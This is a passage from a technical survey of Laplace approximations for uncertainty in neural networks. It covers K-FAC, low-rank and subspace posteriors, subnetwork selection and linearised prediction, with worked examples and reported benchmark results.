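The number in brackets is small if $a$ points in a direction that was common in the training data, and large otherwise. In the example of two correlated weights, it is 0.105 for the input (1, 1) and 2 for (1, −1). A K-FAC posterior can therefore give more uncertain predictions for unfamiliar combinations of input values, even when each value is familiar on its own.

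### Correlations between layers

K-FAC usually sets the curvature between weights in different layers to zero, so the noise sampled for each layer is independent of the noise sampled for the others.

The network with output $w_1w_2$ has one weight in each of two layers, so it isolates the effect of dropping the terms between layers. With the GGN and a prior precision of 1, the full precision matrix at the MAP estimate has 100 on the diagonal and 99 elsewhere. K-FAC keeps only the diagonal. The standard deviation of each weight falls from 0.71 to 0.10, because raising one weight while lowering the other is now penalized as much as any other change of the same size. The standard deviation of the output on the training input, computed from first derivatives, rises from 0.10 to 0.14. An accidental benefit of the narrower Gaussian is that samples no longer travel far enough along the valley to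 reach the region where the quadratic expansion fails.

Martens and Grosse examined this simplification in their digit classifier. The Fisher had large entries linking different layers, but its inverse was concentrated within layers and between neighbouring ones. This is encouraging for a Laplace approximation, whose covariance is the inverse curvature. However, they damped the matrix before inverting it, which strengthens the diagonal. They also developed a version that keeps the links between neighbouring layers. It matched the inverse significantly better but required a more complicated algorithm, and Laplace approximations commonly use the simpler form.

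### K-FAC as a posterior

Ritter, Botev and Barber built the first K-FAC Laplace approximation for deep networks in *A Scalable Laplace Approximation for Neural Networks* (2018). They compared it with a diagonal Laplace approximation and with dropout, which randomly switches off units. Dropout is normally active only during training, but leaving it on at prediction time makes the outputs vary from run to run, and people use this variation to measure uncertainty.

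The K-FAC version gave better uncertainty estimates than either alternative on data unlike the training set. It was also more robust to simple adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an input to cause a mistake. Ritter and colleagues then applied it to a convolutional network that was state of the art at the time, showing that it could work beyond toy problems.

These comparisons support keeping the correlations within layers, but they don't show that networks sampled from a K-FAC posterior predict well in absolute terms. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, cite the 2018 work as showing that averaging the predictions of sampled networks leads to severe underfitting, with the samples fitting the data much worse than the trained network does. They attribute this partly to samples that land where the Gaussian has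 probability but the true posterior has almost none. To address it, they keep the same posterior but make predictions with the network's first-order expansion instead of the network itself.

### Convolutions and attention

The derivation so far assumes that a layer uses its weights once per example. But a convolution applies the same weights to every patch of an image, and a transformer does so to every token in a text. If there are $R$ patches or tokens, the gradient for one example is a sum of $R$ outer products, $\sum_r g_r a_r^{\top}$, so the curvature is not exactly a Kronecker product even for one example.

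Eschenhagen, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures*, distinguish two ways to handle this. "Expand" treats every position as a separate example, averaging $a_ra_r^{\top}$ over all examples and positions and summing $g_rg_r^{\top}$ over them. "Reduce" first averages the inputs and sums the gradients within each example, then forms the two factors from the results.

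A single weight used at two positions, with inputs of 1 and 3, shows how much the choice can matter. The following are expected curvatures for one example when every gradient is either 1 or −1:

| Gradients at the two positions | Exact | Expand | Reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always equal | 16 | 10 | 16 |
| Independent of each other | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Always opposite | 4 | 10 | 0 |

Gradients are equal across positions in a linear network that averages over positions before computing a single loss, much as an image classifier with average pooling does. They are independent when each position has its own label and loss, as in translation, and the positions don't influence each other. Eschenhagen and colleagues proved that, for linear networks with squared error, reduce is exact with a single loss per example and expand is exact with a loss at each position. The result for expand doesn't extend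 even to simple transformers, because attention mixes information from different tokens.

Reduce needs less computation than expand, especially for long inputs. For a layer with 4096 inputs and a text of 1,000 tokens, computing the input factor takes about 800 times fewer operations. Total running time falls by less because both methods still run the network forwards and backwards. When Eschenhagen and colleagues computed the curvature of a small GPT-style language model over a full dataset, reduce took 70 per cent as long as expand. When they trained a Wide ResNet image classifier on batches of 1,024 images, a step took 0.63 seconds with reduce and 1.36 seconds with expand. At 2,048 images, expand ran out of memory.

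They also compared the two on a task closer to Laplace approximation. They trained the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and, every five epochs, adjusted each layer's weight decay using a K-FAC estimate of the marginal likelihood. This required no held-out images because the marginal likelihood is the probability of the training data averaged over the prior.

| Training images | Variant | Test NLL | Test accuracy |
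|---|---|---|---|
| Without augmentation | Expand | 0.42 | 88.9% |
| Without augmentation | Reduce | 0.70 | 86.7% |
| With augmentation | Expand | 0.24 | 92.5% |
| With augmentation | Reduce | 0.35 | 93.5% |

Reduce took 50.5 per cent of the time expand took, but its NLL was much worse in both cases. With augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, reduce was more accurate than expand despite its worse NLL, so its probabilities were probably less well calibrated. Image classification is the setting in which the theory favours reduce, so exactness for linear networks was a poor guide to this result. However, the experiment tested the choice of weight decay during training, and the same gap may not appear when someone fits a Gaussian to a finished network.

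Eschenhagen and colleagues point out that earlier work on transformers used expand without dividing the input factor by $R$. In training, the learning rate or damping can compensate for much of this. In a Laplace approximation for texts of 1,000 tokens, omitting the division would make the data's curvature 1,000 times larger and the Gaussian up to 32 times narrower.

### Correcting the eigenvalues

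Multiplying two averages can also assign curvature to weights that the data don't constrain. For example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs might be trained on two examples. In the first, only input 1 is active and only output 1 has a gradient, and both values are 1. In the second, only input 2 is active and only output 2 has a gradient, and both values are 2.

| Weight | Exact curvature | K-FAC | Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC |
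|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to output 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Input 1 to output 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Input 2 to output 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Input 2 to output 2 | 16 | 8 | 16 |

The weight from input 1 to output 2 has no effect on the loss, because its input and its output gradient are never nonzero together. With a prior precision of 1, its posterior standard deviation should be 1, but K-FAC gives 0.58. The diagonal form would be exact here, since each example involves a single weight. K-FAC is usually the better approximation, but not for every layer.

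George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, proposed a correction that combines the two forms. The eigenvectors of $A\otimes G$ are Kronecker products of the eigenvectors of $A$ and $G$, and its eigenvalues are products of their eigenvalues. The correction keeps these eigenvectors as a new set of coordinates and measures the curvature along each one directly. If the columns of $U_A$ and $U_G$ are the eigenvectors of the two factors, the corrected eigenvalue for the pair $(i,j)$ is

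$$s_{ij}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\left[\left(U_G^{\top}g_n\,a_n^{\top}U_A\right)_{ij}^2\right].$$

This is the diagonal algorithm in rotated coordinates. It rotates each example's gradient matrix, squares the entries and sums the squares over examples. George and colleagues found that the gradients of a small digit classifier were far less correlated in these coordinates than in the original ones, so keeping only the diagonal loses less.

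George and colleagues proved that the corrected matrix is at least as close to the exact block as K-FAC is, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. A Laplace approximation needs a stronger guarantee, because large curvatures dominate that sum, while the posterior is widest in directions of small curvature. The inverse can also remain inaccurate, since the correction ignores any correlations that remain after the rotation. In their experiments, the correction sped up training, but they did not test calibration. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) uses the same correction to estimate how individual training examples affected a model.

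The correction requires another pass over the data after finding the eigenvectors, and one more number per weight. For the 4096 by 4096 layer, this raises storage from 33.6 to 50.3 million entries. Finding the eigenvectors takes time proportional to the cube of the layer's width, but they are useful even without the correction. Adding $\lambda$ to every weight's curvature adds $\lambda$ to each eigenvalue. So, as *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (2021) explains, one can update the prior precision without recomputing the curvature, and the computation is proportional to the number of weights.

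## Low-rank curvature, subspaces and partial networks

K-FAC keeps the correlations within each layer and drops those between layers. Low-rank methods keep correlations across the whole network, but only along a few directions in weight space. There are two kinds, which treat the remaining directions differently. Low-rank curvature simplifies the GGN and leaves the full prior variance in those directions, which overestimates the variance. Subspace inference lets the weights vary only inside a small subspace, which underestimates the variance outside it by setting it to zero.

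### Too wide or too narrow

Let $\gamma_1\ge\gamma_2\ge\dots$ be the eigenvalues of the GGN, summed over the training data, and $q_1,q_2,\dots$ its eigenvectors. Low-rank curvature keeps the $k$ largest eigenvalues and treats the rest as zero. As Daxberger and colleagues note, this is the closest rank-$k$ matrix to the original in the usual matrix norms. With the eigenvectors as the columns of $Q_k$, the precision matrix is

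$$H_k=\lambda I+Q_k\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_k)\,Q_k^{\top}.$$

The Woodbury identity turns the inverse of a simple matrix plus a rank-$k$ term into a problem of size $k$:

$$(A+UCU^{\top})^{-1}=A^{-1}-A^{-1}U\,(C^{-1}+U^{\top}A^{-1}U)^{-1}\,U^{\top}A^{-1}.$$

Here $A=\lambda I$, $U=Q_k$ and $C$ holds the eigenvalues. Because the eigenvectors are orthonormal, the inner matrix is diagonal with entries $1/\gamma_i+1/\lambda$, and the result is

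$$H_k^{-1}=\frac1\lambda\left[I-Q_k\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\lambda}\right)Q_k^{\top}\right].$$

The covariance therefore starts at the prior variance $1/\lambda$ in every direction and shrinks along the $k$ directions with known curvature. If $j$ is the gradient of one output with respect to the weights, the variance of that output, to first order, is

$$j^{\top}H_k^{-1}j=\frac1\lambda\left[\lVert j\rVert^2-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\lambda}\,(q_i^{\top}j)^2\right].$$

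Computing it takes one gradient and $k$ dot products.

Subspace inference restricts the weights to $\theta=\theta_{\text{MAP}}+Pz$, where $P$ has $s$ columns and $z$ has $s$ entries. Substituting this into the quadratic expansion of the loss gives $z$ the precision $P^{\top}HP$, so the covariance of the weights is $P(P^{\top}HP)^{-1}P^{\top}$. If the columns of $P$ are eigenvectors of $H$, the variance along the $i$-th is $1/(\gamma_i+\lambda)$.

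Suppose $\lambda=1$, the eigenvalues are 99 and 9, and the squared projections of the output gradient onto the two eigenvectors are 9 and 1:

| Approximation | From the first eigenvector | From the second | Output variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 9/100 = 0.09 | 1/10 = 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Low-rank curvature, first eigenvector kept | 0.09 | 1/1 = 1 | 1.09 |
| Subspace, first eigenvector only | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

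Low-rank curvature overstates the variance because it discards information from the data. An eigenvalue of 9 is much smaller than one of 99, but it is still large relative to a prior precision of $\lambda = 1$. The number of eigenvectors to keep therefore depends on $\lambda$, since dropping one is safe only when its eigenvalue is well below $\lambda$.

Subspace inference understates the variance because it treats everything outside the subspace as known. Adding more top eigenvectors doesn't fully solve this, since a large network also has many directions with no curvature. Suppose an unfamiliar input has a gradient with the same two projections, plus a squared projection of 4 onto one of these directions. The exact variance is 4.19. Low-rank curvature with both eigenvectors also gives 4.19, while a subspace containing both still gives 0.19.

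### Finding eigenvectors without the matrix

Standard algorithms can find the leading eigenvectors of the GGN without building the matrix, because they only need to multiply it by vectors. For each training example, forward-mode differentiation computes $J_nv$, the rate at which the outputs change as the weights move along $v$. Multiplying by the small matrix $\Lambda_n$ and backpropagating the result gives $J_n^{\top}\Lambda_nJ_nv$, and summing over examples gives the full product. In *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024) estimate that this takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

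Repeated multiplication favours the top eigenvectors. With eigenvalues of 99 and 9, each multiplication makes the first component of a random vector grow 11 times faster than the second. The Lanczos algorithm uses all the intermediate vectors instead of only the last:

1. Start with a random vector of length one.
2. Multiply the current vector by the GGN.
3. Subtract the components along the current and previous vectors, then rescale the remainder to length one. This is the next vector.
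4. After $l$ rounds, collect the coefficients from these steps in an $l\times l$ matrix and find its eigenvectors. They give the weights for combining the stored vectors into approximate eigenvectors of the GGN.

Randomised methods multiply the GGN by a block of random vectors together, then solve a small eigenvalue problem within the span of the results.

In exact arithmetic, the Lanczos vectors are perpendicular. Rounding errors destroy this property, so implementations commonly take each new vector and remove its components along all the earlier ones. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024) used Lanczos with this correction and a very large number of iterations to sample from something close to the full Laplace posterior.

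The correction requires keeping every vector in memory. For a network with 11 million weights, 100 vectors take about 4.5 gigabytes. Miani, Beretta and Hauberg reduce this by storing a random compression, or sketch, of each vector and removing the overlaps afterwards. Memory use then grows logarithmically with the number of weights. The sketches add noise, but the saved memory allows a higher rank, and in their experiments the benefit of the higher rank outweighed the noise when memory was limited.

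Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024), in *Bayes without Underfitting*, keep the prior variance in directions where the GGN is zero and remove all variance elsewhere. In a linearised network, the remaining weight changes don't alter any training prediction, so averaging over them can't worsen the fit to the training data. To draw a sample without computing eigenvectors, the algorithm takes a random vector and removes the part that would change predictions on one batch of training data. It repeats this for each batch, cycling through the data until the vector converges. One cycle takes roughly as long as an epoch of training, and the method worked on a vision transformer with 28 million weights.

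However, this method removes all uncertainty along partly constrained directions. In the example above, the direction with eigenvalue 9 should keep a variance of 0.1, but the method gives it zero. Miani, Roy and Hauberg restrict their argument to data with little noise, such as clean images, where the training predictions should be nearly certain anyway.

### Restoring the diagonal

A low-rank approximation can recover part of the curvature it drops by storing one more number per weight. The exact diagonal of the curvature takes little computation, so one can add back whatever the low-rank matrix is missing on its diagonal. Suppose the example has only two weights and its eigenvectors are their sum and difference. The exact data curvature is then 54 on the diagonal and 45 off the diagonal. Keeping only the first eigenvector gives 49.5 in every entry, so the correction adds 4.5 to each diagonal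 entry. This reduces the output variance from 1.09 to 0.27, much closer to the exact value of 0.19.

Lee, Humt and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Model Uncertainty of Neural Networks in Sparse Information Form*, apply this correction to K-FAC. They start from the eigenvalue-corrected version of each layer, keep only the leading eigenvectors and add a diagonal matrix that makes every diagonal entry exact. In the notation of the previous section, the curvature of a layer becomes

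$$(U_a\otimes U_g)\,S\,(U_a\otimes U_g)^{\top}+D,$$

where $U_a$ and $U_g$ hold selected eigenvectors of the two Kronecker factors, $S$ holds the corrected eigenvalues and $D$ is the diagonal correction.

Each of the layer's eigenvectors is a Kronecker product of one eigenvector from each factor, so keeping only those with the largest eigenvalues can break the Kronecker structure. For example, if the three largest eigenvalues belong to the pairs (1,1), (1,2) and (2,1), storing them requires two eigenvectors from each factor, so Lee and colleagues keep the pair (2,2) as well. The selection then remains a Kronecker product, and the program never has to write out the layer's full-length eigenvectors. Woodbury-style algebra reduces sampling to inverting a matrix whose size is the number of retained pairs.

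The method needs little more memory than a diagonal:

| Network | Diagonal | K-FAC | Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC | Low rank plus diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 45 MB | 362 MB | 407 MB | 47 MB |
| ResNet-50 | 97 MB | 587 MB | 684 MB | 105 MB |
| DenseNet-161 | 109 MB | 1,446 MB | 1,555 MB | 123 MB |

Lee and colleagues checked the approximation on nine small regression datasets, where they could compute each layer's exact curvature. With 95 per cent of the ranks discarded, the approximation's off-diagonal entries were more accurate than those of K-FAC on five datasets and less accurate on four. On CIFAR-10, its ECE was 0.8 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent for K-FAC, 3.6 per cent for a diagonal approximation and 8.2 per cent for the original network, which they had deliberately trained to be overconfident. Each Laplace figure is the best of 300 hyperparameter settings.

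The advantage did not carry over to ImageNet. All the Laplace variants, including the plain diagonal, gave nearly identical, strong results, and Lee and colleagues call the diagonal a strong alternative in practice. They attribute this to tuning, since they treated both the prior precision and the number of examples as free settings. A search over 100 combinations can compensate for considerable error in the curvature. The result is still hard to reconcile with the advice of Daxberger and colleagues against diagonal forms, and it suggests that the difference in performance between the forms depends heavily on how each is tuned.

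### Letting only some weights vary

The simplest subspace is a subset of the weights. Subnetwork Laplace treats the chosen weights as uncertain and fixes all the others at their MAP values. The fixed weights are still used in every prediction, unlike weights removed by pruning.

Last-layer Laplace is the special case in which the chosen weights are those of the final linear layer. The rest of the network acts as a fixed function that turns each input into features. The final layer of a ten-class ResNet-18 has 5,130 weights including biases, so its full covariance matrix takes only about 105 megabytes. Because the logits are linear in these weights, the GGN equals the exact Hessian and the first-order expansion has no error. Gillis and Trappenberg consider last-layer versions the most practical form of Laplace approximation, and later sections report how well calibrated they are. However,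 they ignore uncertainty about the features, so if the network maps a strange image to the same features as a familiar one, both get the same variance.

Fixing a weight can remove nearly all the predicted uncertainty on an unfamiliar input. In the earlier example of two correlated weights, the precision matrix has 10 on the diagonal and 9 elsewhere. If only the first weight may vary, its variance is 0.1, although its true variance is 0.53. The output variance is then 0.1 for both inputs, which is close to the correct value of 0.105 for the familiar input (1, 1) but far below the correct value of 2 for the unfamiliar input (1, −1).

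In *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference*, Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues (2020) argued that a full covariance over a few well-chosen weights is better than a crude one over all of them. They first tested this on a one-dimensional regression problem with two clusters of data and a network of 2,600 weights. Subnetworks kept more of the full method's uncertainty in the gap between the clusters than a last-layer or diagonal approximation did.

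Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues use a selection rule that keeps the weights with the largest posterior variances. Assuming the weights are independent, this minimises a distance between the subnetwork's posterior and the full one. On ResNet-18, they first estimated the variances from the diagonal curvature, but the rule then selected weights attached to units that never activate, because these weights keep their full prior variance. They switched to SWAG, which estimates variances from how the weights move during training and gives zero variance to weights that receive no gradient.

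This version kept 42,438 of the network's 11.2 million weights, the most for which computing a full covariance matrix was feasible. To offset the lost variance, it multiplied the prior precision by the fraction of weights kept, which made the prior variance about 263 times larger. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the subnetwork had a better NLL than an ensemble of five networks at every level of corruption, although the ensemble was more accurate. The subnetwork also beat the ensemble on rotated digits. Choosing the weights at random gave substantially worse results, but a subnetwork of only 1,000 selected weights was still competitive with the ensemble.

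### Which weights matter for the output

A weight with a large variance does not necessarily make the output uncertain. Consider two independent weights in a regression with 100 examples, a noise variance of 1 and a prior precision of 1. Suppose each weight has the same squared gradient on every input:

| Weight | Squared gradient | Variance of the weight | Contribution to output variance |
|---|---|---|---|
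| A | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| B | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.000099 |

Selecting by variance would choose weight B, but weight A contributes 100 times as much to the uncertainty of the output.

Raha, Khare and Patra (2026), in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, build their selection rules on this point. Gradient-Laplace keeps the weights with the largest average squared gradients of the output. Greedy-Laplace starts with twice as many candidates and repeatedly picks the one with the largest diagonal entry in the precision matrix. After each pick, it updates the matrix to remove what the chosen weight already explains, to avoid selecting several weights with nearly the same effect. This rule makes more sense as a search for weights that strongly affect the output in different ways. Raha and colleagues describe the chosen weights as the most variable, but a large precision means a small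 conditional variance.

They also proved that every subnetwork understates the average output variance of the full linearised Laplace approximation, and that adding weights never increases the shortfall. Under further assumptions, as the training set grows, Gradient-Laplace becomes the best way to choose a subnetwork of a given size, and selection by diagonal variance becomes the worst. The main assumption is that the gradients of any two different weights are related in the same way, which is a strong simplification for a real network.

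The experiments compared each subnetwork with the full approximation, averaging over ten training runs. The tasks included predicting a song's release year with a network of 98,801 weights and classifying images in a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with a ResNet of 1.7 million weights. Both new rules came much closer to the full method's output standard deviations than the older ones. At similar sizes, they matched or beat last-layer Laplace. Greedy-Laplace did better than Gradient-Laplace on the ResNet, where correlations between weights matter more.

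Raha and colleagues then used the variances to guide exploration in a simulated decision problem in which high rewards occurred in only 9.75 per cent of situations. With 100 weights, Greedy-Laplace lost the least reward of all the subnetwork methods. With 500 weights, the two new rules performed about equally well, and both lost far less reward than the older rules.

There are two reasons to be careful with the comparison. The older rule that performed badly used diagonal curvature, which Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues had already stopped using on ResNet-18 because it selected inactive weights. The theory also averages over inputs that resemble the training data. If an unusual input gave weight B a squared gradient of 1, it would contribute 0.99 to the output variance, 100 times as much as weight A. A subnetwork chosen for familiar inputs may therefore omit the weights needed to detect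 unfamiliar ones.

### Choosing directions instead of weights

A subspace can also mix many weights in each direction. Faller and Martin (2026), in *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation*, derived the best subspace of a given size for a chosen set of inputs. Let $J$ hold the output gradients for those inputs, so that the full method's covariance between the outputs is $JH^{-1}J^{\top}$. If $U_s$ contains the top $s$ eigenvectors of this output covariance, the best choice is

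$$P=H^{-1}J^{\top}U_s.$$

It reproduces the output covariance as closely as any matrix of rank $s$ can. The example with eigenvalues of 99 and 9 has only one output, so a single direction gives the exact variance of 0.19. This direction combines the two eigenvectors in a ratio of 0.03 to 0.10 (up to signs), giving more weight to the one with less curvature.

The formula requires $H^{-1}$, which is too large to compute. Faller and Martin therefore choose the directions using a K-FAC or diagonal approximation to it and a small sample of training inputs, such as 100 images. They then compute the GGN exactly inside the subspace, where it is only an $s\times s$ matrix. An error in K-FAC can lead to a poor choice of directions, but it doesn't distort the curvature along them.

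On problems small enough for the full method, the ideal subspace matched it closely with a small fraction of the dimensions. The practical version usually came closer to the full method than weight subsets of the same size did. Selecting weights by diagonal variance gave exactly zero output variance on all four regression datasets, so the problem with inactive weights also occurs outside ResNet-18.

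The effect on calibration was less consistent:

| Dataset | Dimensions | ECE, trained network | ECE, weight subsets | ECE, K-FAC-based subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 120 | 4.1% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 120 | 3.8% | 3.7–3.8% | 2.9% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 50 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 100 | 4.0% | 3.9–4.0% | 4.8% |

Comparing equal numbers of dimensions also favours the mixed directions, because it leaves out the memory they need. Each direction has an entry for every weight, so storing 100 of them for the ImageNet network takes about 1.1 billion numbers. The same memory would hold a full covariance matrix for about 33,000 individual weights.

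Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, choose the top eigenvectors of the GGN as their subspace. These are the directions that the data constrain most, so each has little variance. In a regression with noise variance 1, the average squared projection of the training gradients onto eigenvector $i$ is $\gamma_i/N$. Its average contribution to the output variance is therefore

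$$\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\lambda},$$

which is about $1/N$ for every direction that the data determine well. If there are 300 such directions, the top three account for only about 1 per cent of the variance on familiar inputs.

Edeling and Coveney make up for this by basing the curvature on the mean loss instead of the summed loss, which divides it by $N$. They compared the two scalings by adding directions until the 90 per cent intervals of sampled networks contained at least 90 per cent of held-out measurements:

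| Task | Directions needed, mean loss | Directions needed, summed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy sine curves, 50 examples | 2 | 31 |
| Noisy sine curves, 1,000 examples | 2 | 43 |
| Concrete strength, 927 examples | 3 | Not reached; about 60% covered with 50 |

They conclude that the mean loss gives a more compact and stable approximation. However, the test puts the standard scaling at a disadvantage because the intervals reflect only the spread caused by uncertain weights, while the measurements also contain noise. As data accumulate, a correct posterior should become narrower than the noise, and would then fail this test unless one added the noise variance. The mean loss passes because it prevents the posterior from narrowing. Its intervals may be useful in practice, but their width no longer measures how much the data constrain the weights.

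The same scaling reduced the number of valid molecules produced by a model that generates them as strings of text. Edeling and Coveney estimated the eigenvectors from 2,000 of the model's 1.25 million training strings, or about 93,000 tokens. With no uncertainty in the weights, 8,692 of 10,000 generated strings were valid molecules. With uncertainty in three directions, the count was 8,732 under the summed loss and 4,435 under the mean loss. Dividing the curvature by 93,000 can make the Gaussian up to about 300 times wider, wide enough to include weights that no longer produce sensible output.

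David (2025), in *Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks*, follows the curved valley of low loss to try to keep sampled networks where they fit the data. The method takes small steps along the valley and samples weights around several points on the path, using a low-rank set of directions across the valley and a spread tuned on validation data. On CIFAR-100, its average ECE over five trained networks was 1.3 per cent, compared with 9.6 per cent for the networks themselves and 2.8 per cent after temperature scaling. The method also had better NLL and calibration than last-layer Laplace and an ordinary low-rank version of the same rank. Most of the improvement came from the variation across the valley, and following its curve added comparatively little.

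## From uncertain weights to a predicted probability

A prediction requires averaging the network's probabilities over the Gaussian distribution of the weights, and for a deep network no formula gives that average. One approach is to sample several sets of weights, run the network with each and average the softmax outputs. The other is linearised prediction, which replaces the network with its first-order expansion around the MAP weights. The logits then have a Gaussian distribution, and only the step from logits to probabilities still needs an approximation.

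### Why sampled networks fit badly

Sampling often gives much worse predictions, even though it uses the real network. In the earlier example of a network with output $w_1w_2$, samples leave the curved valley of good solutions. With the GGN and a prior precision of 1, the sampled networks' outputs average 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.71, while the MAP network outputs 0.99.

*Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* traces the problem to the directions that the data leave undetermined, where the Gaussian keeps the full width of the prior. A sample can then land far along a direction in which only small changes to the weights are harmless. In the paper's experiments, a network of fixed size underfitted less as the training set grew, and a larger training set leaves fewer such directions. But more data also narrows the Gaussian in other directions, so this test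 doesn't isolate the cause.

Batch normalisation layers, which many image networks contain, also complicate sampling. They store the average activations seen in training. Sampled weights produce different averages, so David passes some training data through each sampled network to recompute them before predicting.

### Linearised prediction

Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the $C$ logits with respect to the weights, taken at the MAP estimate. If the weights move away from that estimate by $\Delta$, the linearised network's logits are

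$$f_{\text{lin}}(x,\,\theta_{\text{MAP}}+\Delta)=J(x)\,\Delta+f(x,\theta_{\text{MAP}}).$$

The linearised network is still a nonlinear function of the input, but it is linear in the weights. If the weights have covariance $\Sigma$, the logits are therefore Gaussian:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x)\sim\mathcal N\!\left(f(x,\theta_{\text{MAP}}),\;J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^{\top}\right).$$

In the two-weight network, both derivatives are 0.995, so raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the linearised output unchanged. The prediction is 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.10, which is sensible because the average of 100 measurements with noise variance 1 has a standard error of 0.10.

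Linearising the network improves its predictions even though it is an approximation. Immer and colleagues argue that anyone who uses the GGN has already made this approximation. The term that the GGN omits from the Hessian vanishes if the model fits every example perfectly, which is unrealistic and would suggest overfitting, or if the network is linear in its weights. The GGN is therefore the exact Hessian of the linearised network. In regression with Gaussian noise, the resulting Gaussian is the linearised network's exact posterior. Putting weights drawn from the Gaussian into the original network combines two different models, and Immer and colleagues blame the underfitting on that mismatch rather than on the Gaussian approximation.

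A classifier whose only weights are a slope and a shift shows how linearising a network can improve its predictions. The labels change from 0 to 1 as the input increases, so the true posterior contains only positive slopes. The Gaussian approximation is symmetric and extends to negative slopes. With a negative slope, the original network predicts the labels in reverse order, while the linearised network extends the original network's behaviour near the MAP estimate and still gives a reasonable curve.

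We can equally describe the Gaussian as a poor posterior for the original network, and the methods at the end of this section are based on that view. Both descriptions fit the two-weight example, but they lead to different remedies.

Immer and colleagues compared the two kinds of prediction using the same K-FAC posterior form, choosing the prior precision for each on validation data:

| Training data | Prediction | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
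|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MAP network | 91.4% | 0.258 | 1.7% |
| FashionMNIST | Sampled networks | 84.4% | 0.942 | 41.1% |
| FashionMNIST | Linearised | 92.3% | 0.244 | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | MAP network | 80.9% | 0.605 | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Sampled networks | 21.7% | 2.114 | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Linearised | 81.4% | 0.601 | 8.4% |

Linearisation clearly repairs the damage from sampling, but the evidence that it improves on the MAP network is weaker. It made calibration worse on CIFAR-10. On eight small tabular datasets, it had a better NLL than sampling every time but beat the MAP network on only three. On a digit dataset, its NLL was worse than the MAP network's, at 0.25 compared with 0.09. It did help to separate CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. The chance that a random house number received a more uncertain prediction than a random CIFAR-10 image rose from 79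 to 84 per cent.

Part of the calibration problem may come from K-FAC. Immer and colleagues also computed the linearised prediction as a Gaussian process, which works with covariances between the outputs on training examples instead of between weights. This keeps the full covariance but needs much more computation as examples are added, so they used only 3,200 training images. On CIFAR-10, the ECE fell to 1.7 per cent and the NLL to 0.555. They attribute the better calibration to the full covariance.

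Most of the computation in linearised prediction goes into $J(x)$, which takes one backward pass per class for each new input. This is manageable with ten classes but impractical for many uses with 1,000. Sampling takes one forward pass per sampled network, however many classes there are. Last-layer Laplace removes the need to choose between linearising and sampling, because its first-order expansion is exact and the derivatives are features the network has already computed.

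### From Gaussian logits to probabilities

The average of the softmax over Gaussian logits has no exact formula. Monte Carlo estimation draws logit vectors from the Gaussian, applies the softmax to each and averages the results. Once the covariance is available, this needs only a factorisation of a $C\times C$ matrix and random numbers, with no further passes through the network. The estimate accounts for correlations between logits and can be made as accurate as desired, but its noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of draws.

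For two classes, the probit formula avoids the noise. If the single logit has mean $m$ and variance $v$, then

$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right).$$

The formula works because the logistic function $\sigma(a)$ is close to $\Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The average of $\Phi$ over a Gaussian has an exact expression, and converting that expression back to a logistic function gives the formula. Applying it takes a single division per input.

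Suppose two inputs have the same MAP logit of 4, but the first resembles the training data and has a logit variance of 1, while the second is unusual and has a variance of 16. The denominators are 1.18 and 2.70, so the logits shrink to 3.39 and 1.48:

| Method | Variance 1 | Variance 16 |
|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Probit formula | 0.967 | 0.815 |
| Accurate numerical integration | 0.972 | 0.819 |
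| Laplace bridge, mean | 0.982 | 0.982 |

The predicted class stays the same, but confidence falls much further on the unusual input. A system that answers only when confidence is above 0.9 would answer the first input and decline the second. Temperature scaling cannot separate the two inputs. The formula's error is about 0.005 in both cases. With a variance of 16, a Monte Carlo estimate from 100 draws has a standard error of 0.03, and matching the formula's accuracy takes several thousand draws.

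Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) point out in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that the formula never moves a prediction across 0.5, because its denominator is always positive. A user can therefore apply the formula to a trained two-class network without losing accuracy.

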